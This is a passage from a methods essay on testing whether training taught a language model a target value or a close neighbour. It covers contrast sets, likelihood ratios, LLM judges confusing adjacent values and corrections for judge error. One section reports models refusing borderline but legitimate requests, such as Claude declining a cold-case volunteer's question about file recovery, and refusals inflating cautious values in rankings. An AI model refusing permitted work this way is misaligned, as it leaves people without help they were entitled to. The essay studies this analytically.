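All three measures describe people, and models may group values differently. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, tested this by training models on 49 values, one at a time, and measuring how each training run shifted 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would shift the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). The researchers also had each model produce responses for and against a value and took the average difference in its internal activations. Similarity between these differences predicted the shifts much better, with a correlation of 0.45. A symmetric measure could have reached at most about 0.89, because training on honesty, say, may affect kindness more than training on kindness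 affects honesty.

Liu and colleagues sorted the values into 16 categories based on theories of human values such as Schwartz's, and these groups matched the measured effects better than random groups did, by 1.62 standard deviations. Groups based on activations did better, at 2.61, and groups based on descriptions did worse, at 0.95. So an evaluator can start with the neighbours that theory suggests and add any that are close to the target in the model's activations. If the model under test is closed, they can probably find these in an open model, since the similarities in different models correlated at 0.84 on average. But those models came from only two families, Olmo and Qwen.

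### A graded set of neighbours

The target view should be compared with neighbours at several distances, because each distance tests something different. An opposite view tests whether the questions work at all. An unrelated view shows whether training changed something general, such as how readily the model takes a side. Two or three close views test whether the model learned the target view specifically. The set should also include any other view that the training data would support, even if it has little in common with the target.

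In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that the same fine-tuning data can teach different values. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable, accessible things. They trained a second copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats that expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

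A developer who had only the cheese chats and wanted to teach affordability would also need to test for pro-American values, even though no theory of values groups the two together. The table lists rivals that developer might test for. All entries except the target and the pro-American view are invented for illustration.

| Role | View | Question that separates it from affordability |
|---|---|---|
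| Opposite | Prefer expensive and rare things | Is a numbered print a better gift than a poster? |
| Distant | Prefer new experiences | Should we try the costly new restaurant or go back to the cheap one? |
| Close | Spend as little as possible, including public money | Should the city raise taxes to make buses free? |
| Close | Avoid waste | Should I buy a cheap disposable razor or an expensive one that lasts for decades? |
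| Also fits the data | Prefer American things | Should I buy a cheap imported bicycle or an expensive American one? |

If the evaluator leaves out the true nearest neighbour, the result will look more specific than it is. Suppose training raises the share of responses expressing the target by 40 percentage points, and the largest rise for any neighbour in the test is 5. The target leads by 35 points, but if an untested neighbour rose by 38, the real lead is only 2. Adding another neighbour to this comparison can only reduce the lead or leave it unchanged, so the reported lead is an upper limit on the real one. A judge who has to pick one view from a fixed list makes the problem worse, because the judge will assign most responses typical of the missing neighbour to the target.

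Large sets of value questions tend to leave out the nearest neighbours. Liu and colleagues removed the 116 of their 2,145 value pairs with the most similar descriptions, because it is hard to write conflicts between such values. They could still measure how training on one value in a removed pair affected the second, but only through questions that set the second against a third value. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from Anthropic's catalogue of 3,307 values. If each value had five close neighbours, only about 230 of those pairs (about 0.15%) would be close ones.

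No evaluator can list every neighbour, but two precautions help. Someone who took no part in the training can propose a rival, ideally after reading the training data. The evaluator can also make a very close neighbour by changing one principle in the target document, such as by reversing the order of two priorities. The evaluator then knows exactly where the two views differ, which makes the questions easier to write.

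### How shared questions hide the difference

Two parties agree on 30 of the 38 statements in a questionnaire. A developer trains a model on the first party's programme, but the model ends up with exactly the second party's views. It gives the first party's answer to 30 statements, a score of 79%. If the baseline agreed with the first party on 20 statements, or 53%, the developer sees a rise of 26 percentage points, none of which is specific to the first party.

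In general, if s is the share of questions that the two views answer alike and t is how often the model sides with the target on the rest, a model that answers the shared questions correctly has a score of

s + (1 − s)t

When 30 of the 38 questions are shared, the total score differs by only 21 percentage points between t = 0 and t = 1, and ordinary mistakes can easily hide a difference that small. A model that learned the right party but answers one question in five wrong scores 80%, almost the same as a model that learned the wrong party. On the eight separating questions, the first model gives the target's answer about six times and the second never does. Adding more shared questions makes the total less informative. If only 8 of 100 questions separated the parties, a perfect follower of the wrong one would score 92%.

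*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) gives a real example in which the rival to the instructed value is the model's own default. Ten vision-language models saw images of household scenes and were asked what a robot should do, for example whether to mop up a spill or comfort a crying woman. They were then told to prioritise a particular value. When that value favoured the action the model already preferred, the models chose correctly in 65–80% of cases. When it conflicted with the default, they chose correctly in only 13–25%, where random choice would give about 20%.

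An evaluator who tested only the matching cases would have concluded that the instruction worked, although a model that ignored it could have done just as well. In conflicting cases, the models followed the instruction only 16–29% of the time even when they identified the value correctly, so the problem wasn't mainly that they didn't know which action went with which value. Fine-tuning one model raised its accuracy on the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%.

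Research on editing facts in models had the same problem. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) first used an existing test that checks an unrelated fact after each edit. All seven editing methods scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, and the unedited model scored 24.2%. The test could hardly detect damage because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects, and a randomly chosen fact is rarely about one of them.

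"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert, with *neighbourhood prompts* about other subjects that share the original property. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, other physicists should remain physicists. On these prompts, the unedited GPT-2 XL rated the true property more likely than the inserted one in 78.1% of cases. After editing, that figure ranged from 5.5% to 75.4%, depending on the method. The method that scored 5.5% had made the new fact more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 97% of rewordings. After two of the methods had edited Curie's field, the model's output also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine.

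Model-editing researchers still use neighbour tests like this, and some have made them stricter. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) put the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt, so that the model processes the statement that Curie worked in medicine just before completing a sentence about Millikan. An evaluator of values could similarly state the target's answer to a shared question before asking a separating one. If the model gives the neighbour's answer only when the separating question is asked alone, the stated answer is influencing its response.

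### Changing one detail at a time

A good separating question differs from a shared question in as few details as possible. If the two questions also differ in topic or tone, the evaluator can't tell what caused the model to answer differently. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for language tests in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A *contrast set* is a group of test items that differ by small edits which change the correct answer. In one example, the claim is that uniforms should be worn at school, and the argument against it is that uniforms emphasise social divisions. Changing "worn" to "banned" means the same argument supports the claim.

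Gardner and colleagues had researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, write the edits. The writers did not check the edits against a model, because that would have tailored the test to one model's mistakes. An edit usually took one to three minutes. A model gets credit for *consistency* only if it answers every item in a set correctly, including the original. The table gives percentages for three of their ten datasets, each with one edit per original item. The people tested were researchers who had not written the items.

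| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, both right | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People did almost as well on the edited items as on the originals, so the edits had not simply made the questions confusing. The models date from 2019 and 2020, and current ones would do much better, but the consistency scores still matter for test design. They are close to the product of the scores on the original and edited items, which for IMDb is 0.938 × 0.842 = 79%, so a correct answer to the original item was hardly any evidence that the model would also get the edited version right.

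Larger sets are harder to get fully right. A model that is right 85% of the time on each item, independently, gets 72% of two-item sets fully right but only 44% of five-item sets. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can show that a model has not learned the intended distinction but cannot prove that it has, because no set contains every possible edit.

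For values, the edit should change one view's answer but not the other's. The two welfare questions from the start are an example, since only the numbers differ. Tradition and conformity, which are close on Schwartz's circle, can be separated in the same way. Suppose Ana's family has held a religious meal every autumn for generations, and Ana would rather stop. The rest of the family wants to keep the meal in the first version of the question and drop it in the second. Someone who puts tradition first would tell Ana to keep it both times. Someone who puts conformity first would tell her to go along with her family, keeping it in the first version and dropping it in the second. Someone who puts self-direction first would tell her to do what she prefers, which is to drop it both times. Changing this one detail separates all three values, and the vocabulary can't explain the different answers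 because it is nearly the same in both versions.

More recent value benchmarks mostly use models to write candidate questions and then discard many of the candidates. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* reached more than 410,000 scenarios this way. Han, Kim and Jo kept 8,707 of 16,000 candidates for *RobotValues*, and Liu and colleagues kept 11,188 of about 40,600. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2020 that a program could write the edits in a contrast set only if it could already do the task. Today's models often can, so experts can spend their time choosing the distinctions and checking the drafts. But most of these benchmarks use a new scenario for each pair of values instead of editing one scenario until the answer changes, so they lose much of the control that contrast sets provide.

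### How much one answer is worth

Even people who share a value system don't all answer alike, so a separating question rarely settles the matter alone. The *log-likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an answer favours one view over another. If 80% of the target's holders would say yes to a question and 30% of the neighbour's holders would, then

- a yes adds ln(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98 to the evidence for the target
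- a no adds ln(0.2 / 0.7) = −1.25

A no counts for more than a yes because a no is rarer among holders of the target view than a yes is among holders of the neighbouring view. For seven yes answers and three no answers to such questions, the total is 7 × 0.98 − 3 × 1.25 = 3.11. Raising e to that power gives about 22, so if the evaluator considered both views equally likely at first, the odds are now about 22 to 1 in favour of the target. If the two groups would say yes to a question equally often, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the question doesn't help separate the two views, however well it measures the target.

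An evaluator can use the same calculation to estimate how many questions to write. If the model answers like the target's holders, each question of this kind adds 0.53 to the log odds on average, so about six of them would bring the odds to 20 to 1. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other would say yes, the average gain falls to 0.02, and the evaluator would need about 150 questions.

The method treats the answers as independent, but answers to ten rewordings of the same question are not. Ten yes answers to ten different questions would give odds of about 18,000 to 1, while ten yes answers to rewordings of one question may be worth little more than a single yes, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1. It is also safer to keep probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%, because with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, one slip by the model would rule out a view completely.

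The odds also compare only the two views in the calculation. Suppose 70% of a third view's holders would say yes to each of the ten questions. Seven yes answers and three no answers would favour that view over the target by about 1.3 to 1. The evaluator would report odds of 22 to 1 for the target without knowing that an omitted neighbour explained the answers at least as well.

### How questions go wrong

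The probabilities should come from people who hold each view, because neither experts nor models can reliably guess what those people would endorse. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write responses meant to express particular values, but only 11.25% matched the intended value. They also sampled texts from two older datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, and asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts. Only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts appealed to people in the way their value labels implied.

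For their own benchmark, they used people's ratings instead of the intended labels. An average of 46 people rated each of 520 responses, and the raters also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. A response counted as a measure of a value if its ratings correlated with the raters' scores on that value at 0.3 or more in either direction, with p < 0.05. Of 5,200 response-value pairs, 549 passed. But with 46 raters, a correlation that large occurs by chance about 4% of the time, so roughly 220 pairs would pass even if no response were related to any value. A test of close neighbours needs more raters, or a second group to confirm the questions that passed.

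The wording of an option can reveal the expected answer. If a model's training examples about tradition often contain the word "heritage", the model may choose an option with that word regardless of what the option means. Gardner and colleagues cite a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does, so a model can use them to guess the label without comparing the sentences.

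Contrast sets help with this, and so does asking about the same issue from both sides. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. Each pair frames opposite sides of a debate, and a language model judges whether the two responses express the same view. A model that only follows the wording will change sides and fail, but any model that holds its view firmly will pass, even if that view is a neighbouring one. Paired prompts can therefore check whether a question's wording determines the answer, but they don't replace questions that separate neighbouring views.

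A model can answer questions that overlap with its training topics from memory, and new questions in the same format can also be too easy. The fine-tuning in *RobotValues* raised a model's accuracy from 32% to 78% on unseen questions about household scenes from the same benchmark. On a similar task with questions from *Value Portrait*, the same model's accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%. If the developer had tested only on household scenes, most of the improvement would have looked like a general ability to follow a stated value.

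A test can also confound values with topics. If all the questions on tradition are about family and all those on self-direction are about work, a model that has become more careful about family will look more traditional. *GYROval* (2026) avoids this by crossing seven themes, four types of decision and eight facets of cultural values, with one question for each of the 224 combinations. An evaluator can then check whether a shift toward one facet appears in every theme or only in one.

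The answer format should also stay the same across the views. *STONIC* (2026) used 5,144 situations to compare how models rate a response, choose between two responses and write their own. A model may rate one response highly, choose another when two values conflict, and raise a third consideration when it writes its own. Averaging these results, or comparing a rating for the target with a choice for a neighbour, would make it hard to separate the effect of the format from a difference in values.

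Refusals are harder to deal with. Each question from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* sets two values against each other, and a judge scores the response from 0 to 6 on both. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing", in which a volunteer on a cold case asks how police recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and scored 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. A ranking based on such comparisons counts this as a win for legal justice, although the model hardly served either value.

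Most items with this flaw favour the cautious value. *Where do LLM values come from* found that many models' value rankings follow their general readiness to refuse, and it traces the link to the sample responses that guide the judge. For some values, such as intellectual property rights, the top-scoring samples are consistently refusals. The researchers rebuilt the test with questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse and samples that contain no refusals. The new rankings still correlated with how often refusals had expressed each value in the old test, because a model that expresses one cautious value tends to express others too. So removing refusals from a test does not remove a general shift toward caution. When the target is a cautious value, such as privacy, general caution should be one of the neighbours.

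An evaluator should also count refusals separately from answers. Suppose a baseline refuses 60 of 100 questions and gives the target's answer to 24 of the other 40. After training, the model refuses only 10 and gives the target's answer to 54 of the other 90. The target's share rose from 24% to 54% of all questions but stayed at 60% of answered questions. Even the second comparison can mislead, because the 50 newly answered questions may differ from the first 40, so the safest figure uses only the questions that both models answered. *STONIC* similarly leaves a value unscored, instead of counting it as zero, when the response gives no evidence about it.

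Questions close to the line where a model refuses may not measure its priorities. Hua and colleagues rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that each model ranked highly, and this generally did not change how often the models refused. They suggest that training has given the models something like fixed rules about refusal, which override other values. This is weak evidence, because their handwritten set had only 10 such requests. But evaluators can easily avoid the problem by asking about choices that no model would refuse to discuss.

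Finally, some differences are too fine to test. Hua and colleagues asked a language model to merge the most similar labels in a list of 3,302 values, and 2,940 remained, many of them hard to interpret without reading the questions behind them. Before using a pair of close views, an evaluator can give the draft questions to people who hold each one. If people who hold the target view split almost evenly on a question, it can't show that a model has learned that view, even if an expert is sure of the correct answer. Prioritarians, for example, will split on many questions about welfare. The developer then has to specify one version of the view, or treat all its versions as one target and test that target against views its holders clearly reject.

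## Checking that the judge can tell close values apart

Even good separating questions can give misleading results if the judge confuses the target with a neighbour. Its errors can make precise learning look like a cluster shift, or the reverse. Suppose a judge correctly labels 70% of the responses that express universalism and labels the other 30% as benevolence. It correctly labels 97% of the responses that express benevolence and labels the other 3% as universalism. The table shows what this judge would report for three trained models, in percentage points over the baseline.

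| What the model learned | True rise in universalism | True rise in benevolence | Reported rise in universalism | Reported rise in benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism only | 50 | 0 | 35 | 15 |
| Benevolence only | 0 | 50 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| Both equally | 30 | 30 | 22 | 38 |

The first model learned only universalism, but its benevolence score from the judge rose too. The third model moved equally toward both values, but the judge's scores put benevolence 16 points ahead. A developer trying to teach benevolence could wrongly conclude that the model had learned it more than universalism, while one trying to teach universalism could conclude that they had taught the wrong value.

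### Which values models confuse

Language models confuse these two values, mostly in one direction. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave 21 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values on Schwartz's circle. Each model ranked the three values that best fitted each text. The researchers excluded one model from their analysis of mistakes because it gave usable answers to only 58% of the texts. The other 20 ranked the correct value first for 68.3% of the texts and among their three choices for 89.2%. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, ranked the correct value first for 85.9%.

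These texts were probably easier than the responses a judge would normally read. Two other language models chose the values counted as correct, and the researchers kept only texts on which those two agreed. The models agreed on about a third of the 43,165 texts both examined, and the final 1,000 came from the highest-scoring of these.

In 50.9% of the 6,153 mistakes, the wrong answer was a value next to the correct one on the circle. Each value has two neighbours among the nine possible wrong answers, so picking wrong answers at random would give about 22%. But models also choose some labels more often than others, and a model that often answers "benevolence" will often give that answer wrongly without confusing benevolence with any particular value.

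To allow for this, Chetvergov and colleagues built a null model, which simulates what the mistakes would look like if these habits alone caused them. For each language model, they listed the correct value and the wrong label for every mistake, then shuffled the wrong labels among the mistakes. This kept the number of mistakes for each value and the number of uses of each wrong label the same. They repeated the shuffle 10,000 times and compared the results with the real mistakes.

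Suppose a model mislabels six universalism texts and six achievement texts, answering "benevolence" six times and "power" six times. If we shuffle these wrong labels across the 12 texts, three of the six universalism texts will be labeled "benevolence" on average. If the model actually gave five of them that label, it made this confusion about 1.7 times as often as we would expect from how often it wrongly answers "benevolence" overall. A model that answered "benevolence" all 12 times would show no excess, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing.

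Adjacent values accounted for 50.9% of the real mistakes and 24.4% of the shuffled ones, so label habits explain very little of the real figure. Opposite values accounted for 6.4% of the real mistakes and 10.8% of the shuffled ones. Of the 90 possible confusions of one value with another, eight occurred more often than the null model predicted, both overall and consistently across models. The table gives the confusion rates for four pairs of values, as a percentage of the texts that express the value in question.

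| Pair | First labelled as second | Second labelled as first |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism, benevolence | 29.5 | 2.9 |
| Conformity, security | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| Tradition, conformity | 13.7 | 2.3 |
| Stimulation, hedonism | 18.2 | 14.5 |

The models confuse stimulation and hedonism in both directions, but in the other three pairs they mostly mistake one value for the other and not the reverse. A single accuracy figure for each pair would not show this difference. The researchers also looked at six common mistakes and read the 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same one. In 23 of these texts, the models labelled universalism as benevolence, typically by reading concern for everyone as care for particular people.

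Individual judges can be far worse than average. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR 10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite 3.3 8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were no more alike in their mistakes than models from different families. An evaluator therefore has to test the exact model that will serve as the judge.

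Better instructions might prevent some of these mistakes. The instructions gave the models only the names of the values, without definitions or examples. When the models chose an adjacent value by mistake, they ranked the correct one second or third 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other mistakes. So an evaluator could first ask the judge to rank the values, then give it definitions of the top two and ask it to choose between them. For universalism and benevolence, the definitions should make clear that the two differ in who benefits.

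### How far people agree

Human annotators also disagreed about many of the texts. Two of the twelve annotators independently chose one value for each text, using a guide with definitions and examples, and they agreed on 62.4% of the texts. A judge that always matched one annotator would therefore match the other only 62.4% of the time.

On average, an annotator chose the value that the study counted as correct 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma did. But language models decided which values counted as correct, and Gemma may read texts the same way they do, so its higher score doesn't show that it reads values better than people do.

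Ambiguous texts explain only a small part of the models' mistakes. Both annotators confirmed the correct value for 611 texts. On these, the models' accuracy was 70.6%, slightly higher than on the full set, and all eight recurring confusions remained.

Annotators disagree partly because they have to name a single value when a text can express two. An evaluator can let them mark a second value, or report results separately for the responses they agree on. It is best to measure agreement on the trained models' own responses before choosing a judge. If informed readers can't tell whether a response expresses the target value or a neighbouring one, a better judge won't help, and the evaluator needs questions that draw out clearer responses.

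### Opposites and near misses

A judge can look excellent when the test contains only opposites. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* by making an easy and a hard test from the same collection of dialogues. The collection contains responses written to show a high or low level of one Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism). The judge reads a personality description, the dialogue and a response, then rates from 1 to 5 how well the response fits the description.

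In the easy set, each correct combination has one wrong counterpart with the opposite description, such as low openness instead of high. In the hard set, each has two wrong counterparts. One keeps the response but describes a different trait at the same level, such as high neuroticism instead of high agreeableness. The other keeps the description but uses a response written for a different trait, such as high extraversion, in the same situation.

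Li and colleagues report several measures of how well a judge separates correct combinations from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct combination scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Their pairwise measure is the same except that it compares each correct combination only with its own counterparts. Strict group accuracy is the percentage of groups in which the correct combination scores higher than every counterpart, so a tie counts as a failure. The human figures come from three annotators who rated 50 groups from each set.

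| Measure | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, AUC | 98.96 | 77.96 |
| GPT-5.4, pairwise | 98.5 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.4, strict group accuracy | 97.0 | 44.6 |
| People, AUC | 99.4 | 87.8 |
| People, strict group accuracy | 98.0 | 75.0 |

GPT-5.4's fall in strict group accuracy from 97.0% to 44.6% exaggerates the change in its ability. Random scores without ties would give 50% on the easy set but only 33% on the hard set, where the correct combination has to beat two counterparts. Ties also lower the hard-set score. Without them, GPT-5.4 would have lost 21.1% of its comparisons on the hard set and, with two comparisons per group, failed at most 42.2% of the groups. It failed 55.4%, so at least 13% of its comparisons were ties. The pairwise measure avoids both problems, and its fall from 98.5% to 78.9% is still large.

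Li and colleagues propose a method called PRISM to improve on a single overall rating. It asks the judge separately about what the response is trying to do, how it treats the other person and what style of language it uses. For each question, the judge chooses between three descriptions. For high agreeableness, the options for how the response treats the other person are warm and accommodating, unclear, and blunt. PRISM averages the probabilities that the judge gives to the option that matches the trait on each question, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 give a score of 0.7.

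With Qwen2.5 as the judge, this raised strict group accuracy on the hard set from 36.5% to 68.2%. With Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 60.3%. But random scores would do far better than 3.9%, so Llama's ratings must have tied in most groups, whereas probabilities hardly ever tie. On the pairwise measure, which gives half credit for ties, Qwen improved from 71.7% to 80.9% and Llama from 58.3% to 75.9%.

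It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from dividing the question into three. Qwen reached between 77% and 79% on the pairwise measure with any one of PRISM's questions alone, so concrete options and finer scores may account for most of the gain. PRISM also needs access to the judge's probabilities, and Li and colleagues tested it only on open models. When they asked GPT-5.4 to consider the same aspects in words before giving a rating, its strict group accuracy on the hard set rose by only two points.

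The hard set doesn't contain neighbours in the sense of value systems that agree on most questions. Extraversion and agreeableness are different traits, and one person can be high in both. In one example, a friend congratulates Eesha on finishing writing a book. In the correct response for high agreeableness, she thanks him for his kindness. In a response written for high extraversion, she thanks him for his help and offers to take him out to dinner. The test counts the second response as wrong for an agreeable person, but many readers would find it perfectly agreeable, so a judge that gives both responses the top score may be right.

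The dialogue about the book gives an agreeable person and an extraverted person little reason to behave differently. A better test would use a situation that separates them, such as one where the friend is tired and would rather stay in. An agreeable person would go along with this, while an extraverted person might try to talk him into going to a party. Evaluators can test a judge on values in the same way, using responses to questions that people with different values would answer differently. They can also include very close pairs, such as intellectual curiosity and creative imagination, which are both parts of openness.

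### Comparing values and methods together

An evaluator without labelled responses can still check whether a judge measures two values separately. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. *Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same trait agree. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure of one trait does not merely track a related trait.

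Suppose an evaluator measures universalism and benevolence in 100 simulated people, once with multiple-choice questions that have a fixed scoring key and once with a judge's ratings of free responses. The correlations in the table are invented.

| | Universalism, choices | Benevolence, choices | Universalism, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, choices | 0.50 | | |
| Universalism, judge | 0.60 | 0.35 | |
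| Benevolence, judge | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The main criteria are that the correlation between two measures of the same value should be

- clearly above zero, which is true of both 0.60 and 0.55
- higher than the correlations between different values measured by different methods, which are 0.35 and 0.30 here
- higher than the correlations between different values measured by the same method, which are 0.50 for the choices and 0.70 for the judge.

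The judge fails the last criterion because its ratings of the two values correlate more strongly with each other than with the multiple-choice results for either value. It may be rating something universalism and benevolence share, such as warmth. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of correlations among the traits under every method. The diagonal of the full matrix shows the reliability of each measure, which matters because an unreliable measure can't correlate strongly with anything.

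*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* applied the three main criteria to six personality traits in 75 well-known characters and public figures, played by language models. The simulated people rated themselves in a questionnaire, chose between actions in 30 situations and wrote answers to 18 open questions, which a language model scored. The researchers tested each of the six traits with three pairs of methods, four models and five ways of describing the person, which makes the 360 tests mentioned earlier. The first criterion held in 99% of them, the second in 79%, the third in 71% and all three in 68%.

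A few traits accounted for most of the failures. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination passed the second criterion in 33% of its tests and the third in 18%. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the only close pair among the six traits, so a study with more such pairs would probably have had a pass rate below 68%. These two traits are also related in real people, so a judge's scores for them should correlate somewhat. An evaluator can check whether that correlation is too high by comparing it with the correlation in human ratings of the same responses.

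Low correlations between different traits are reassuring only if measures of the same trait agree. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two automatic methods of measuring psychological traits in text had an average correlation of only 0.06 for the same trait, and the correlations between different traits were similarly low. The paper concludes that neither method systematically confuses distinct traits, but two sets of random numbers would also produce correlations this low.

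Two methods can also agree because they share a bias. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared what models said about themselves with how people and language models rated their behaviour. For responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with a user, the self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. With 25 models and a p-value of 0.04, this is only suggestive. Language models' ratings of wordiness also correlated much more strongly with word count than people's did (0.87 compared with 0.44). At least one of the methods in a matrix should therefore use human raters or a fixed scoring key.

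### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If an evaluator knows how often the judge makes each mistake, they can estimate the true share of responses that express a value. Let x be this share for universalism. Let t be the probability that the judge labels a universalist response correctly, and f the probability that it labels another response as universalist. The judge will then report a share of

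p = t·x + f·(1 − x)

and solving for x gives

x = (p − f) / (t − f)

The judge from the start of this section has t = 0.70 and f = 0.03. If it labels 50% of a model's responses as universalism and the rest as benevolence, the corrected share for universalism is (0.50 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03) = 70%, more than twice the share for benevolence.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as judges. To estimate t and f, the evaluator compares the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of responses. The sample doesn't need the same mix of values as the test, so it can include 100 responses for each value even if one of them is rare in practice.

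The evaluator can also correct a rise over the baseline by dividing the reported rise by t − f, provided t and f are the same before and after training. With this judge, a reported rise from 20% to 50% corresponds to a true rise from 25% to 70%, or about 45 percentage points instead of 30.

With more than two values, a single f isn't enough, because the judge may often mistake benevolence for universalism but hardly ever mistake hedonism for it. The evaluator then needs a full table of how often the judge gives each label to responses that express each value. For the first model at the start of this section, the true rises U in universalism and B in benevolence have to satisfy

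0.70·U + 0.03·B = 35

0.30·U + 0.97·B = 15

The solution is U = 50 and B = 0, so the apparent rise in benevolence disappears. For larger tables, the evaluator inverts the matrix of label rates.

Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 items into six grades, with 200 labelled items for the correction. For one grade with 250 items, the judge assigned an average of 312. The corrected estimate was 265, but the standard error rose from about 2 items to 12. A table for ten values has 90 error rates to estimate, so a table with only the target value, its closest neighbours and a category for everything else is more practical.

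### When the correction fails

The correction divides by t − f, so it becomes unstable when the judge gives the label almost as often to the wrong responses as to the right ones. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share as

Var(x) = [p(1 − p)/n + x²·t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − x)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²

where n is the number of responses that the judge labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled responses that do and do not express the value. For 500 judged responses and 100 human labels of each kind, the example above gives 70% with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the judge instead labelled 40% of universalist responses and 30% of others as universalism, and reported 35%, the estimate would be 50% with a margin of 78 points. The true share could then be anything from 0 to 100%.

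Very low reported rates are also hard to interpret. If the judge reports 2% and f is 3%, the corrected share is −1.5%, which is impossible. The evaluator can only conclude that the value is too rare for this judge to measure. If the judge misses most cases, the value may not be rare at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in a transaction agent's conversations, and warns that a rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. In a test of values, a judge that recognises one in five responses expressing a neighbour would report a true rise of 20 points as a rise of 4, and the trained model would look far more specific than it is.

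The error rates also have to come from text similar to the responses under test, because training can change how easy a value is to recognise. Suppose 40% of a model's responses express universalism both before and after training. Before training, the wording is vague and the judge recognises half of those responses. After training, the model uses textbook phrases such as "the welfare of all people", and the judge recognises 90%. With f still at 3%, the reported share rises from 22% to 38%, although the true share is still 40%.

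*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed error rates can mislead badly. Mistral Large judged answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction made the result worse because the judge was much better at checking Qwen's answers. Its t − f was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

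Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead as about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting t − f with a confidence interval for every model, and making a weaker claim when t − f is low or differs between models.

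For a test of values, people would therefore need to label responses from the baseline, the model trained on the target and the models trained on its neighbours, ideally without knowing which model wrote each one. The error rates that Chetvergov and colleagues measured help predict which mistakes to look for, but they come from Russian texts and can't replace this labelling. The human labels are uncertain too. If two annotators agree on only 62% of responses, t and f depend on whose labels the evaluator treats as correct.

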